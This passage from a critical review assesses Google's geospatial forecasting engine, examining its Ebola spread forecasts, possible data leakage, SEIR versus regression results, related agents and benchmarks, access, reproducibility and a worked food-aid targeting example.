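However, both versions of the engine started with INRB's signals and its way of preparing them, including the delay correction and the mobility matrix. So the test shows how much the engine could add to an expert forecast when it had the experts' data and methods, but not whether a health ministry without such experts could have got the same result from a short request.

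The request wrongly defines Recall@10 as "how many of the top 10 predicted zones actually get invaded", which is precision. The engine listed ten zones in each of five weeks, and 15 of those 50 entries were right, so its precision was 30%. A perfect forecast would have reached only 36%, because there were 18 invaded zones to find and 50 entries.

The mistake probably didn't harm the ranking, because the list always has ten zones and any change that puts one more infected zone on it improves both scores. But the scores measure different things. A health team would have been warned about most of the newly infected zones, but about seven in ten of its warnings would not have come true within the week. Some of those zones may have become infected a week or two later, in which case the preparation wasn't wasted. False alarms also do little harm here compared with missing a zone.

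### How much can one or two zones show?

The engine's improvement over INRB's forecast is 10.3 percentage points, or about two of the 18 zones. It predicted 15, and 73% would be about 13. A forecast that correctly predicts 73% of new zones on average would still get 15 or more out of 18 about a quarter of the time by luck, and 73% is well within the engine's own confidence interval.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. A standard formula that treats the 18 zones as independent reproduces it. But several zones can become infected from the same source in the same week, and a model that gets one of them right will tend to get the others right too.

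The 73% may not refer to the same 18 zones. Thirteen out of 18 is 72.2%, which rounds to 72%. Scores of 8 out of 11 or 11 out of 15 would round to 73%, so INRB's figure may come from other weeks or another set of zones. Ma and colleagues attribute it to an online publication by the Epidemiological.org Consortium, but don't say which zones or dates it covers, or whether it is a score for the chance of infection or for the priority list. Using the priority list would be unfair to INRB, because that list is deliberately based on more than where the virus will go.

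The researchers may already have a better comparison, because their record of the engine's work includes a stage in which it reproduced the baseline. If that worked, they could score the reproduced forecast on the same 18 zones and publish the result beside the engine's, listing the zones each method identified. It would help a lot to know whether the two methods disagreed about two zones or eight.

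The numbers of zones that the engine's two versions caught differ by only one, so we can't tell whether the extra data helped. It's also unclear what the extra data were. In the results table, the version that caught 14 zones has no PDFM embeddings, but in the paper's discussion it does.

A simpler baseline is also missing. Outbreaks usually spread to places that are easy to reach from infected ones, so one baseline would be a list of the ten uninfected zones with the shortest travel time to an affected zone. Gavi reports that INRB's researchers found in a separate study that public travel-time data alone identified at-risk zones with considerable accuracy. If that list would have caught 13 or 14 of the 18 zones, neither the engine nor INRB's forecast adds much for this purpose.

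### Infected or detected?

Both forecasts predict where laboratories will confirm cases, which can differ from where the virus spreads. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease agency, describes an estimate that between 2,321 and 8,011 people had caught the virus by 13 June, when laboratories had confirmed 782 cases. So some of the 18 zones probably had patients before their first confirmed case, and other zones with patients may not have been counted as infected.

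A model could therefore score well partly by learning where testing is good. For example, the number of health facilities in a zone might indicate how quickly the first patient there is found, as well as how likely the virus is to arrive. A forecast can also influence its own results, because the zones it lists become more likely to report a case if officials send testing teams there.

Predicting an early confirmation is still useful, because the response in a zone usually starts with a confirmed case. But the zones where nobody is testing for Ebola may need a warning most, and a forecast earns no credit in this evaluation for identifying them.

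### Was this done in real time?

The engine seems to have made its forecasts after the test dates had passed, as if each date were the present. Ma and colleagues describe the result as real-time prediction, but almost certainly nobody issued these forecasts in June. The request lists all five test dates together, the last forecast couldn't be scored before 13 July, and the paper cites a copy of INRB's case registry from 1 August.

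Researchers often do this, and it can be a fair test if the engine sees only what was known on each date. That could have gone wrong in three ways.

The most serious problem is that the engine's date check can miss late reports. A registry downloaded in August might list a case under 5 June, when the patient fell ill, even though it was confirmed on 12 June. Deleting everything dated after 8 June would leave that case in.

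Ma and colleagues say that the inputs include confirmed cases by date of symptoms. They define the target as the rise in a zone's total of confirmed cases, but don't say which date determines when a case is added to the total. If they used the date of symptoms for the inputs and the date of confirmation for the target, a zone could count as uninfected on 8 June while its first case was already among the inputs, which would give the engine the answer it was supposed to predict. Nothing in the paper shows or rules out that this happened.

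Even if the dates match, complete records would help the engine by giving it an accurate count of recent cases in the neighbouring zones. A forecaster in June had to estimate the cases not yet reported. If INRB's 73% comes from forecasts made at the time, INRB had to work with late reports and the engine perhaps didn't.

This can be checked because INRB keeps its registry on GitHub, which stores earlier versions of files, and the government's situation reports are dated. According to ECDC's review, later situation reports revise earlier figures, so the researchers would need the versions available on each test date. Ma and colleagues don't mention using them.

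The second problem could come from the other covariates. The Feature Gate, the engine's set of rules against leakage, accepts data from before or during the period being predicted. For a forecast made on 8 June, that period is the following week, so the rule would admit data from 14 June. The engine also searches the open web, which by August had many maps showing where the outbreak had spread. Most of the listed covariates, such as population and roads, change too slowly for this to matter. The Flowminder report that supplied the phone data also predates all five forecasts.

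The third is the choice of settings. A fair test would use earlier weeks to choose the inputs and the model, then run the chosen version once on the test weeks. The request includes training dates and test dates but no separate dates for making these choices. If the 18 zones are independent, scores vary by about 1.7 zones through chance alone. Trying several versions on the test weeks and reporting the best could easily add a zone to the score, although versions of the same model usually agree too much for the gain to be very large.

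Google could test whether the engine can foresee where Ebola will spread by freezing it, publishing every Monday the ten zones it predicts will be affected next, and checking them against later WHO reports. Ebola has reached enough new zones to make this possible. WHO's count of affected zones rose from 60 on 26 August to 69 on 2 December.

### Ranking zones and counting cases

Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of modelling the outbreak. One is a regression using XGBoost, the boosted trees described earlier, which learns from past weeks what kinds of zone tend to have rising case numbers. The other is an SEIR model, which simulates how the disease spreads. It divides the people in each zone into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead.

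An SEIR model moves people between these groups day by day. In an invented zone, nearly everybody is susceptible, 24 people are exposed and 10 are infectious. Each infectious person infects 0.2 others a day, so two people become exposed. The exposed stage lasts eight days on average, so three of the 24 become infectious. The infectious stage lasts ten days on average, so one of the 10 recovers or dies. The next day starts with 23 exposed and 12 infectious people, and the model repeats the calculation. Over ten days, each patient infects 0.2 × 10 = 2 others. For the real outbreak, ECDC's review includes a model estimate of between 1.29 and 3.06.

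These are the test results, with the error in predicted case numbers as a root mean square:

| Model | Inputs | Top-10 accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Baseline | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| Regression | With Google's covariates | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Regression | With PDFM embeddings | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| SEIR | Baseline | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| SEIR | With PDFM embeddings | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| SEIR | With learned covariates | 0.4 | 0.9 |

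The best regression ranks zones twice as well as the best SEIR model, but the SEIR model predicts case numbers much more accurately. This makes sense because, in a zone that already has patients, the SEIR equations describe how one group of patients leads to the next. In an uninfected zone, the exposed and infectious groups are both empty, so the SEIR prediction depends entirely on how well the model represents travel from elsewhere. The regression can use other information, such as what recently infected zones had in common.

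Ma and colleagues suggest using the regression to find new zones and the SEIR model to help decide how many beds and staff each zone needs. That seems sensible, but the SEIR model's error of 0.9 needs an explanation first, because it is about an eighth of the baseline's and they don't say what the learned covariates were. The doubts about late reports apply here too, since the numbers would be much easier to predict with access to complete case records.

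The ranking scores can't be compared directly with the 83.3%. Ma and colleagues don't define top-10 accuracy, but every value is a multiple of 0.1, so it is probably the share of correct zones among ten. They say this comparison covers zones in Ituri and North Kivu, while the main test covers the whole country. The scores may also include zones that already had cases.

Adding PDFM's embeddings made the regression worse. Its ranking score fell from 0.8 to 0.7, a difference of one zone in ten that could be chance, but its error in case numbers also rose by about a fifth. Both measures also got worse on the validation data, where the ranking score fell from 0.8 to 0.6. These results contradict the claim that combining covariates and embeddings works best on every benchmark, and cast some doubt on whether PDFM was responsible for the fifteenth zone in the main test.

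Muslim and colleagues had found something similar with cholera in the DRC, where PDFM didn't reliably improve forecasts one or two weeks ahead but did help at eight weeks. Data on recent cases and travel already contain most of what a one-week forecast needs. For Ebola, PDFM did halve the SEIR model's error, perhaps because the embeddings added information about places and the links between them that the model lacked.

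### How other forecasts did

Other groups also predicted the outbreak's course in May and June, often for different purposes. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, published by the US CDC on 5 June, projected total cases. According to ECDC, it gave a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases within three months if only 20% of patients were isolated, and near certainty of fewer than 10,000 infections if 95% were.

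The DRC had 5,794 confirmed cases on 26 August. That doesn't refute the higher projection, because the true number of infections is unknown and may have been several times as large. Nobody knows exactly what share of patients were isolated, either. However, ECDC thought the model might overestimate, because it assumed each patient infected about 2.5 others, compared with 1.4 in an earlier outbreak of the same virus.

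Epistorm ranked the places outside the affected area that were most likely to receive a case. Its list of 22 May put Kasese in Uganda first, with 37% of the risk, followed by Kigali, Pakuba and the Congolese city of Bukavu. By 31 May, Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) had recorded three importations to Kampala and one to Bukavu. These are little help in judging the ranking, because Epistorm was already treating Kampala as a source of further spread and may have known about the Bukavu case when it made the list.

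A group at Sorbonne University estimated the risk of Ebola reaching Europe by air travel, and France was among the most exposed countries in all six of its scenarios. ESCMID reports that France later detected an imported case. One case is weak evidence for a model, but the group did make its prediction beforehand.

Flowminder's work is the closest to the engine's task. In late May it ranked health zones by how many people arrived from the three zones at the centre of the outbreak. By 1 June, 8 of its top 10 and 14 of its top 20 had confirmed cases, according to Flowminder (2026). That is a much higher proportion than the engine's 15 out of 50, but the two figures measure different things. Unlike the engine's list, Flowminder's could include zones that already had cases when it appeared. Flowminder's list also came early, when the virus was reaching the zones with the closest links to Bunia.

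INRB's researchers later studied the same weeks in more detail in *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026). They found that the number of zones reporting cases rose by 12 between 10 May and 1 June. According to Gavi's account of the study, phone data from March, before anyone had noticed the outbreak, strongly predicted which zones would report infections, but population size alone did not. Dav Ebengo and Ciara Judge co-wrote both this study and Google's paper.

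On 29 June, Flowminder's *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) identified areas at risk across the country, including Kisangani, a major transport hub far to the west of Ituri that had no confirmed cases. By 17 July, Flowminder was mapping where people travelled from three of the city's health zones, and Ma and colleagues mention that two zones there, Makiso-Kisangani and Lubunga, had confirmed cases.

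A jump like that is harder to predict than spread to the next zone along the road, and more useful to know about. Google's last two forecasts cover the weeks from 29 June to 13 July, when Kisangani may have had its first cases. But Ma and colleagues don't name the 15 zones the engine predicted or the three it missed, so it is unclear whether the engine predicted the spread to Kisangani.

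## How much does it do alone, and who can use it?

Google's main practical claim for the engine is that it saves time. Pasumarthi and Shetty say that it cuts weeks of work to minutes, and the technical paper adds that it lets non-experts build predictive models "instantly". The published evidence for the time savings is a log of one job, and nobody has published a test of the claim about non-experts.

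### The 55-minute log

The job was the Ebola forecast. Ma and colleagues report that the engine took 793 steps over three sessions:

| Session | Steps | Minutes | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 15.8 | Setting up and reproducing the baseline |
| 2 | 348 | 23.8 | Turning the data into model inputs and speeding up the code |
| 3 | 250 | 15.6 | Comparing sets of inputs and model settings |
| Total | 793 | 55.2 | |

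The engine takes about four seconds per step, which is much faster than any analyst. But the log covers only the time the engine was running. If an engineer read the results of the first session, fixed a problem and started the second session the next morning, the logged total would still be 55 minutes. Ma and colleagues don't say what happened between sessions or whether this was the first attempt.

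None of the session descriptions mentions a search for data, although Google names that as one of the slow parts of the work. Some searching may have happened during the set-up. But people had already done much of the hardest collecting. Somebody had copied daily counts of cases, deaths and traced contacts by hand from the Congolese authorities' PDF reports, and had added three health zones that were missing from the main case list. Flowminder had turned phone records into estimates of travel. The engine then reproduced the baseline in its first session. So 55 minutes is roughly how long it took to extend an existing analysis, and a request about a country without an INRB would start with much less of the work already done.

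Ma and colleagues also say that a forecasting workflow of this kind can have more than 700 steps, which they cite as a sign of how laborious it is. That number is close to 793, so it may come from the engine's own log. If so, it is a poor measure of human effort, because an analyst might do in one script what an agent does in dozens of small actions.

Neither the paper nor the announcement gives a source for the "weeks" figure or reports a timed comparison with a human team. A fair comparison would give both sides the same question and files, let the human team use a general-purpose coding agent, and measure the time until an independent reviewer accepted the map. The engine might still be much faster, but the gap would be smaller than weeks against minutes, because the review takes time whoever made the map.

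### What the researchers typed

The published requests show how much people had decided before the engine started. Ma and colleagues give six examples:

| Request | What the researchers specified |
|---|---|
| Ebola | The kind of model, three training dates, five test dates, which zones to test, a one-week horizon and the score |
| Hunger in Nigeria | The method, two WFP measures, where to get them and the size of area wanted |
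| Social vulnerability, postal codes | The kind of model, the target's full formula (including how to rank ties) and the score |
| Social vulnerability, counties | The kind of model, the target, four of its ingredients and the score |
| High cholesterol | The kind of model, the target's variable name and the score |
| Hazard scores | The kind of model, an ablation, the target and the score |

In real use, the user would normally supply survey results too.

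These are specialists' requests, since a user has to know what spatial regression or super-resolution is to ask for it. None of the six resembles what a programme officer at an aid agency might type, such as "Which districts need food most?" The engine's language model could probably turn that question into a sensible modelling task, but Ma and colleagues don't report testing this.

The hazard request is a template with a blank for the target's name, so the researchers could reuse it for all 20 scores. It also tells the engine to run an ablation. The engine chose which inputs to keep, but the researchers had already decided that it should compare them.

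The Nigerian request is contradictory because it specifies estimates for local government areas but describes these as hexagons of one square kilometre, when the average local government area in Nigeria covers more than a thousand square kilometres. The published results are for local government areas, which is the sensible reading. An experienced analyst would have asked which one the client meant, because the two maps need different data and would have very different errors. Ma and colleagues describe no step for clarifying such a request with the user.

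### Systems that improve code against a score

Ma and colleagues contrast the engine with two other Google systems that automate research but divide the work differently, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) and AlphaEvolve. In both, a language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model repeatedly rewrites the most promising versions. Both have reached expert-level results in several sciences, but a person has to define the problem and the score first.

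For a hunger map, somebody would have to give ERA a finished table of districts and a formula for scoring predictions. ERA could then try to invent a better method than any standard one. The engine can start without the table, but it searches much more narrowly for a model, only choosing from a few common types and adjusting their settings.

The two approaches could work together, with the engine making the table and ERA improving the model. The results so far suggest that the table matters more, because new covariates improved the predictions in the US health test far more than the automatic model search did.

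Ma and colleagues say the engine also differs by working out the objective itself. The published requests are weak evidence for this, because five of the six specify the score to report, and the Nigerian one specifies the method instead.

### The agent that answers questions

The Geospatial Reasoning agent, which Google announced in October 2025, is a closer relative. A year later Google tested it far more systematically than the engine. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, compared four set-ups built on the same language model:

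- the language model alone
- the model with web search, Google Maps and the ability to run code
- the model with all of the agent's specialist tools, but without its planning instructions
- the full agent

They ran the whole comparison with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four sets of questions. GeoExpertQueries has 101 open-ended problems based on the work of real practitioners. For each problem, three experts who didn't know what tools the agent had wrote separate plans for solving it, which the researchers combined into one. A language model then graded each answer against that plan, giving credit for any sound route to the result. GeoKTools has 305 questions with definite answers, which need between one and four types of tool. The other two sets came from outside Google. For the two new sets, the scores below come from questions that the researchers had held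 back for testing:

| Questions | Without specialist tools | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| GeoExpertQueries | 3 | 63 |
| GeoKTools | 41 | 86 |
| CBGB, 45 questions on Earth observation | 20 at most | Over 80 |
| UnivEARTH, 140 yes-or-no questions | Over 85 | Over 85 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, but each set has its own marking scheme, so they can't be compared between rows.

The last row is a reason to be cautious about tests of this kind. The UnivEARTH questions come from NASA articles, and a model with no access to satellite data could answer most of them from its training data.

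On the open-ended problems, most of the improvement came from the specialist tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they raised the score from 3 to 52, and the planning instructions raised it to 63. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can reflect limited access to data rather than poor reasoning. So part of the agent's lead comes from Google's data and tools, which a rival with an equally good language model might not have. A score of 63 also leaves plenty of room for improvement. The score measures how well an answer matches what experts would do, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

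Ma and colleagues varied the data that went into their models, but they didn't compare the engine with an ordinary coding agent given the same request. An ordinary agent could download census data and train boosted trees, which may be most of what the US health result required. Running both on the same 21 health indicators would show what the engine adds.

### What people outside Google say

Jonathan Crowe, who writes a blog about maps, is openly sceptical about generative AI. In *A Google Maps Roundup*, Crowe (2026) says it makes poor maps out of the box and notes that Google agrees, since the company wrote in an October post that general-purpose models struggle with spatial problems. He calls Google's tools "pro-level stuff", which fits the published requests better than the claim about non-experts.

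Geoawesome's *Tech for Earth*, a column for people who work with maps and satellite data, was more enthusiastic. It called the engine the most substantial release of the month and said there was "nobody in the middle" between the question and the trained model. That is a fair description of those steps, although people did a good deal of work before they began.

Most reports from users concern the question-answering agent, and they are published through Google. *Google 地理空間 AI 工具升級 強化地球數據分析助解環境挑戰* (葉, 2026), for example, describes Google's October post. The World Health Organization's Africa office used the agent during the Ebola outbreak to study remote mining routes, and within minutes identified 48 exposed communities with more than 45,500 people at risk. The charity People in Need analysed 14 past cyclone tracks to find villages at high risk, a job that had taken days by hand. GiveDirectly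 estimated how many people were in the path of Tropical Cyclone Maila's winds.

These examples make the claim about speed more believable, though for a simpler kind of work. Laying a storm track over a population map combines existing measurements and forecasts, and a user can check the result by looking at the two maps. The engine makes predictions for places where nobody has measured the target, so a wrong answer is much harder to notice.

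Universities and companies have built similar agents. Slonim and colleagues name ClimateAgent, NORA, Earth-Agent and GeoNatureAgent among the academic ones, and say that such systems typically use public satellite catalogues and open-source mapping software. These systems therefore have less data than Google's agent, but should be easier for outsiders to inspect and rebuild. Slonim and colleagues also say that no evaluation results have been published for three commercial products, including one from the satellite company Planet.

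### The case for fewer tools

An agent doesn't always do better with more tools. In Slonim and colleagues' results on GeoKTools, the language model scored higher with no tools than with search, maps and code. Perhaps it ran long, failed searches with the general tools when it could have made a decent estimate from memory.

Their agent groups its dozens of specialist tools into skills and loads the full instructions for a skill only when a question requires it, which saves space in the context window. They also cite practitioners' advice to prefer simple designs, and research showing that teams of agents introduce new kinds of failure.

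The agent that trains the engine's models cannot fetch or change data, but the engine's data search has much more freedom. An aid agency might reasonably want to turn off open-web search and use only Data Commons and Google Earth Engine. It would lose some local sources, which can be the best ones in a poor country, but it would have fewer datasets to check, and a second run would be more likely to find the same ones.

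### Who can use it now?

In early November 2026, Google's Earth AI site invited visitors to try Ask Google Earth, which answers plain-language questions inside Google Earth. Google's *Get started with Ask Google Earth* suggests asking where to build a solar farm in Nevada, or which neighbourhoods of Boston have no public park. The Earth AI site also let people sign up to preview deeper analysis, and offered businesses a way to connect Earth AI tools, including predictive modelling, to their own agents.

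The two sentences on that site that seem to describe the engine give no price, eligibility rules or launch date.

An outsider may be able to get something similar through the question-answering agent. 葉 reports that Google has widened experimental access to it, including through an interface that lets other companies' agents send it tasks. Users can upload their own tables and map files, and each answer shows the plan and sources so experts can review them. The agent can also train custom predictive models, but it is unclear whether those models go through the engine's data search and Feature Gate.

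葉 also reports one user of the engine itself, the Congolese Epidemic Modelling and Intelligence Unit, which has estimated the risk of Ebola spreading with it. But the unit hosts the INRB case registry that Google used in the Ebola test, and INRB researchers co-wrote Google's paper, so this is continued use by a partner and not yet adoption by an outside group.

Access to the engine's inputs is much better, although the terms vary. Ma and colleagues list them as follows:

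| Input | Access |
|---|---|
| Data Commons | Free |
| OpenStreetMap | Free and open source |
| Weather data from Open-Meteo and NOAA | Free |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | Public |
| Google Earth Engine | Free for research |
| PDFM embeddings | Early release and research use |
| Google Maps Platform Insights | Billed through Google Cloud |

The terms in the last three rows could matter to a charity. Deciding where to send food may not count as research, so the charity would have to check whether it could use Earth Engine for free and whether PDFM's terms allow this use. A user would also need to know who pays for the Maps data and for a language model that takes hundreds of steps. Ma and colleagues don't say how much a run costs.

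They also give no link to the engine's code. No title in Google Research's list of Earth AI posts from the August announcement to mid-October mentions a release of the engine. Google has been more open with related work. It released the code of its flood-forecasting framework in June, and Slonim and colleagues published practice questions, grading instructions and scoring code for their two new benchmarks.

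### Could anyone repeat a result?

Ma and colleagues call the language models inside the engine "black-box orchestrators" and don't name them. The choice of model could affect the results. Slonim and colleagues, who did name their models, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both of their new benchmarks with everything else unchanged. Anyone who rebuilt the engine with a different model might get different covariates and a different map, and couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or from a mistake.

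The engine also searches the live web, where sources change. Even official data change, Slonim and colleagues note, because agencies reprocess satellite archives, revise reference datasets and redraw boundaries. Google's *Overview of Gemini capabilities in Google Earth* warns that the same request may produce different responses. The engine is a separate system, but its responses will probably vary too.

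Ma and colleagues don't report how much the engine's results vary between runs. Their confidence intervals reflect uncertainty from the places or zones in each test, not from rerunning the engine. If one run relies on vegetation and another on food prices, a district's estimate could go from 35% to 45% even though nothing there has changed. An agency could guard against this by running the same request five times and treating any district whose estimate varies a lot as unknown.

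Repeating the whole search may be unrealistic, since two human analysts would also choose different data. A reviewer could more realistically check a finished map, which requires the final table, the list of places hidden for testing, the trained model and the versions of any embeddings. The engine already records its data sources, so saving the rest should be easy. However, the terms for PDFM may limit who can receive a copy.

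Outsiders can also settle some of the open questions without the engine. The CDC's health estimates and the census figures are public, so anybody with a laptop could train a model on the census figures alone and see how close it comes to 76.8%. Google's health test lacks this comparison. The Nigerian test is harder to check because it depends on household survey data that WFP supplied to the researchers.

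### One decision about food

Google's request for the Nigerian map says that its purpose is to find areas of high need "for targeted aid distribution". Here is an invented version of that decision. An agency can supply food to three of eight areas, each with 10,000 households. The predictions miss by 10 points on average, the same as the engine's error for local areas in Nigeria:

| Area | Households short of food | Prediction |
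|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 45% | 35% |
| D | 40% | 50% |
| E | 35% | 45% |
| F | 30% | 40% |
| G | 25% | 30% |
| H | 20% | 5% |

Following the map, the agency sends the food to B, D and E, where 12,500 households are short of food. The best choice was A, B and C, where 15,000 are. So 2,500 fewer hungry households get help, and the hungriest area gets nothing. The agency might never find out, because it has little reason to send staff to an area that the map shows as average.

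Using the map is still better than choosing areas at random. Three random areas would contain 11,250 hungry households on average. The three chosen with the map contain 1,250 more than that, and the best possible choice would contain 3,750 more.

A specialist could improve the decision without any modelling software. E is only five points ahead of A on the map, which is half the average error, so the map isn't accurate enough to choose between them for the last delivery. A quick survey of A, E and F, or a few calls to local clinics, would be a good use of money before the lorries leave.

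Somebody must also check that the prediction target fits the agency's aim. The map ranks areas by the share of households that are hungry. If area G had 30,000 households, 7,500 of them would be hungry, more than in any other area, but it would still rank seventh. The agency has to choose between helping the most people and helping the worst-affected places, and a user who just asks for a map of hunger makes that choice without noticing.

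The most important check may be to ask what information the model lacks. In Nigeria, the engine's final model distinguished places only by night lights and vegetation. The candidate data included records of fatalities and news reports, but neither is in the final list of inputs. Fields can turn green with weeds after fighting has driven the farmers away, and a model that had learned to associate greenery with food would rate such a district as well supplied. People who work there would spot the mistake at once, but only if someone showed them the map.

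The technical checks also require training. An expert would ask whether the test withheld data for whole states, since the unsurveyed states have no data at all, and whether any covariate resulted from earlier aid. The Feature Gate can't replace that expert, because it depends on the user's definition of the target. Google's specialists published a request that misdefined their main Ebola score and a table that seems to list many covariates beside the wrong hazard. Non-experts can't be expected to catch errors that the system's builders missed.

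Despite these limits, a charity without a data team still has reason to consider the engine. Pasumarthi and Shetty argue that slow modelling is an especially severe problem in humanitarian crises, and that the engine helps organisations build models without specialised engineering teams. Without a quick, imperfect map, such a charity may have to rely on last year's figures or a guess. Even an accurate map can't help direct food aid if it arrives after the food has gone out. If the engine produces a draft in an hour and a specialist spends two days checking it, the agency still gets its map much sooner than it would by hand, and one specialist could do this for several agencies.

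That argument is strongest for a new problem in a place that nobody has modelled. Nigerian hunger is a less convincing example, because WFP already publishes predictions for places without surveys in its HungerMap. An agency there needs to know whether the engine's map is better as well as faster to produce.
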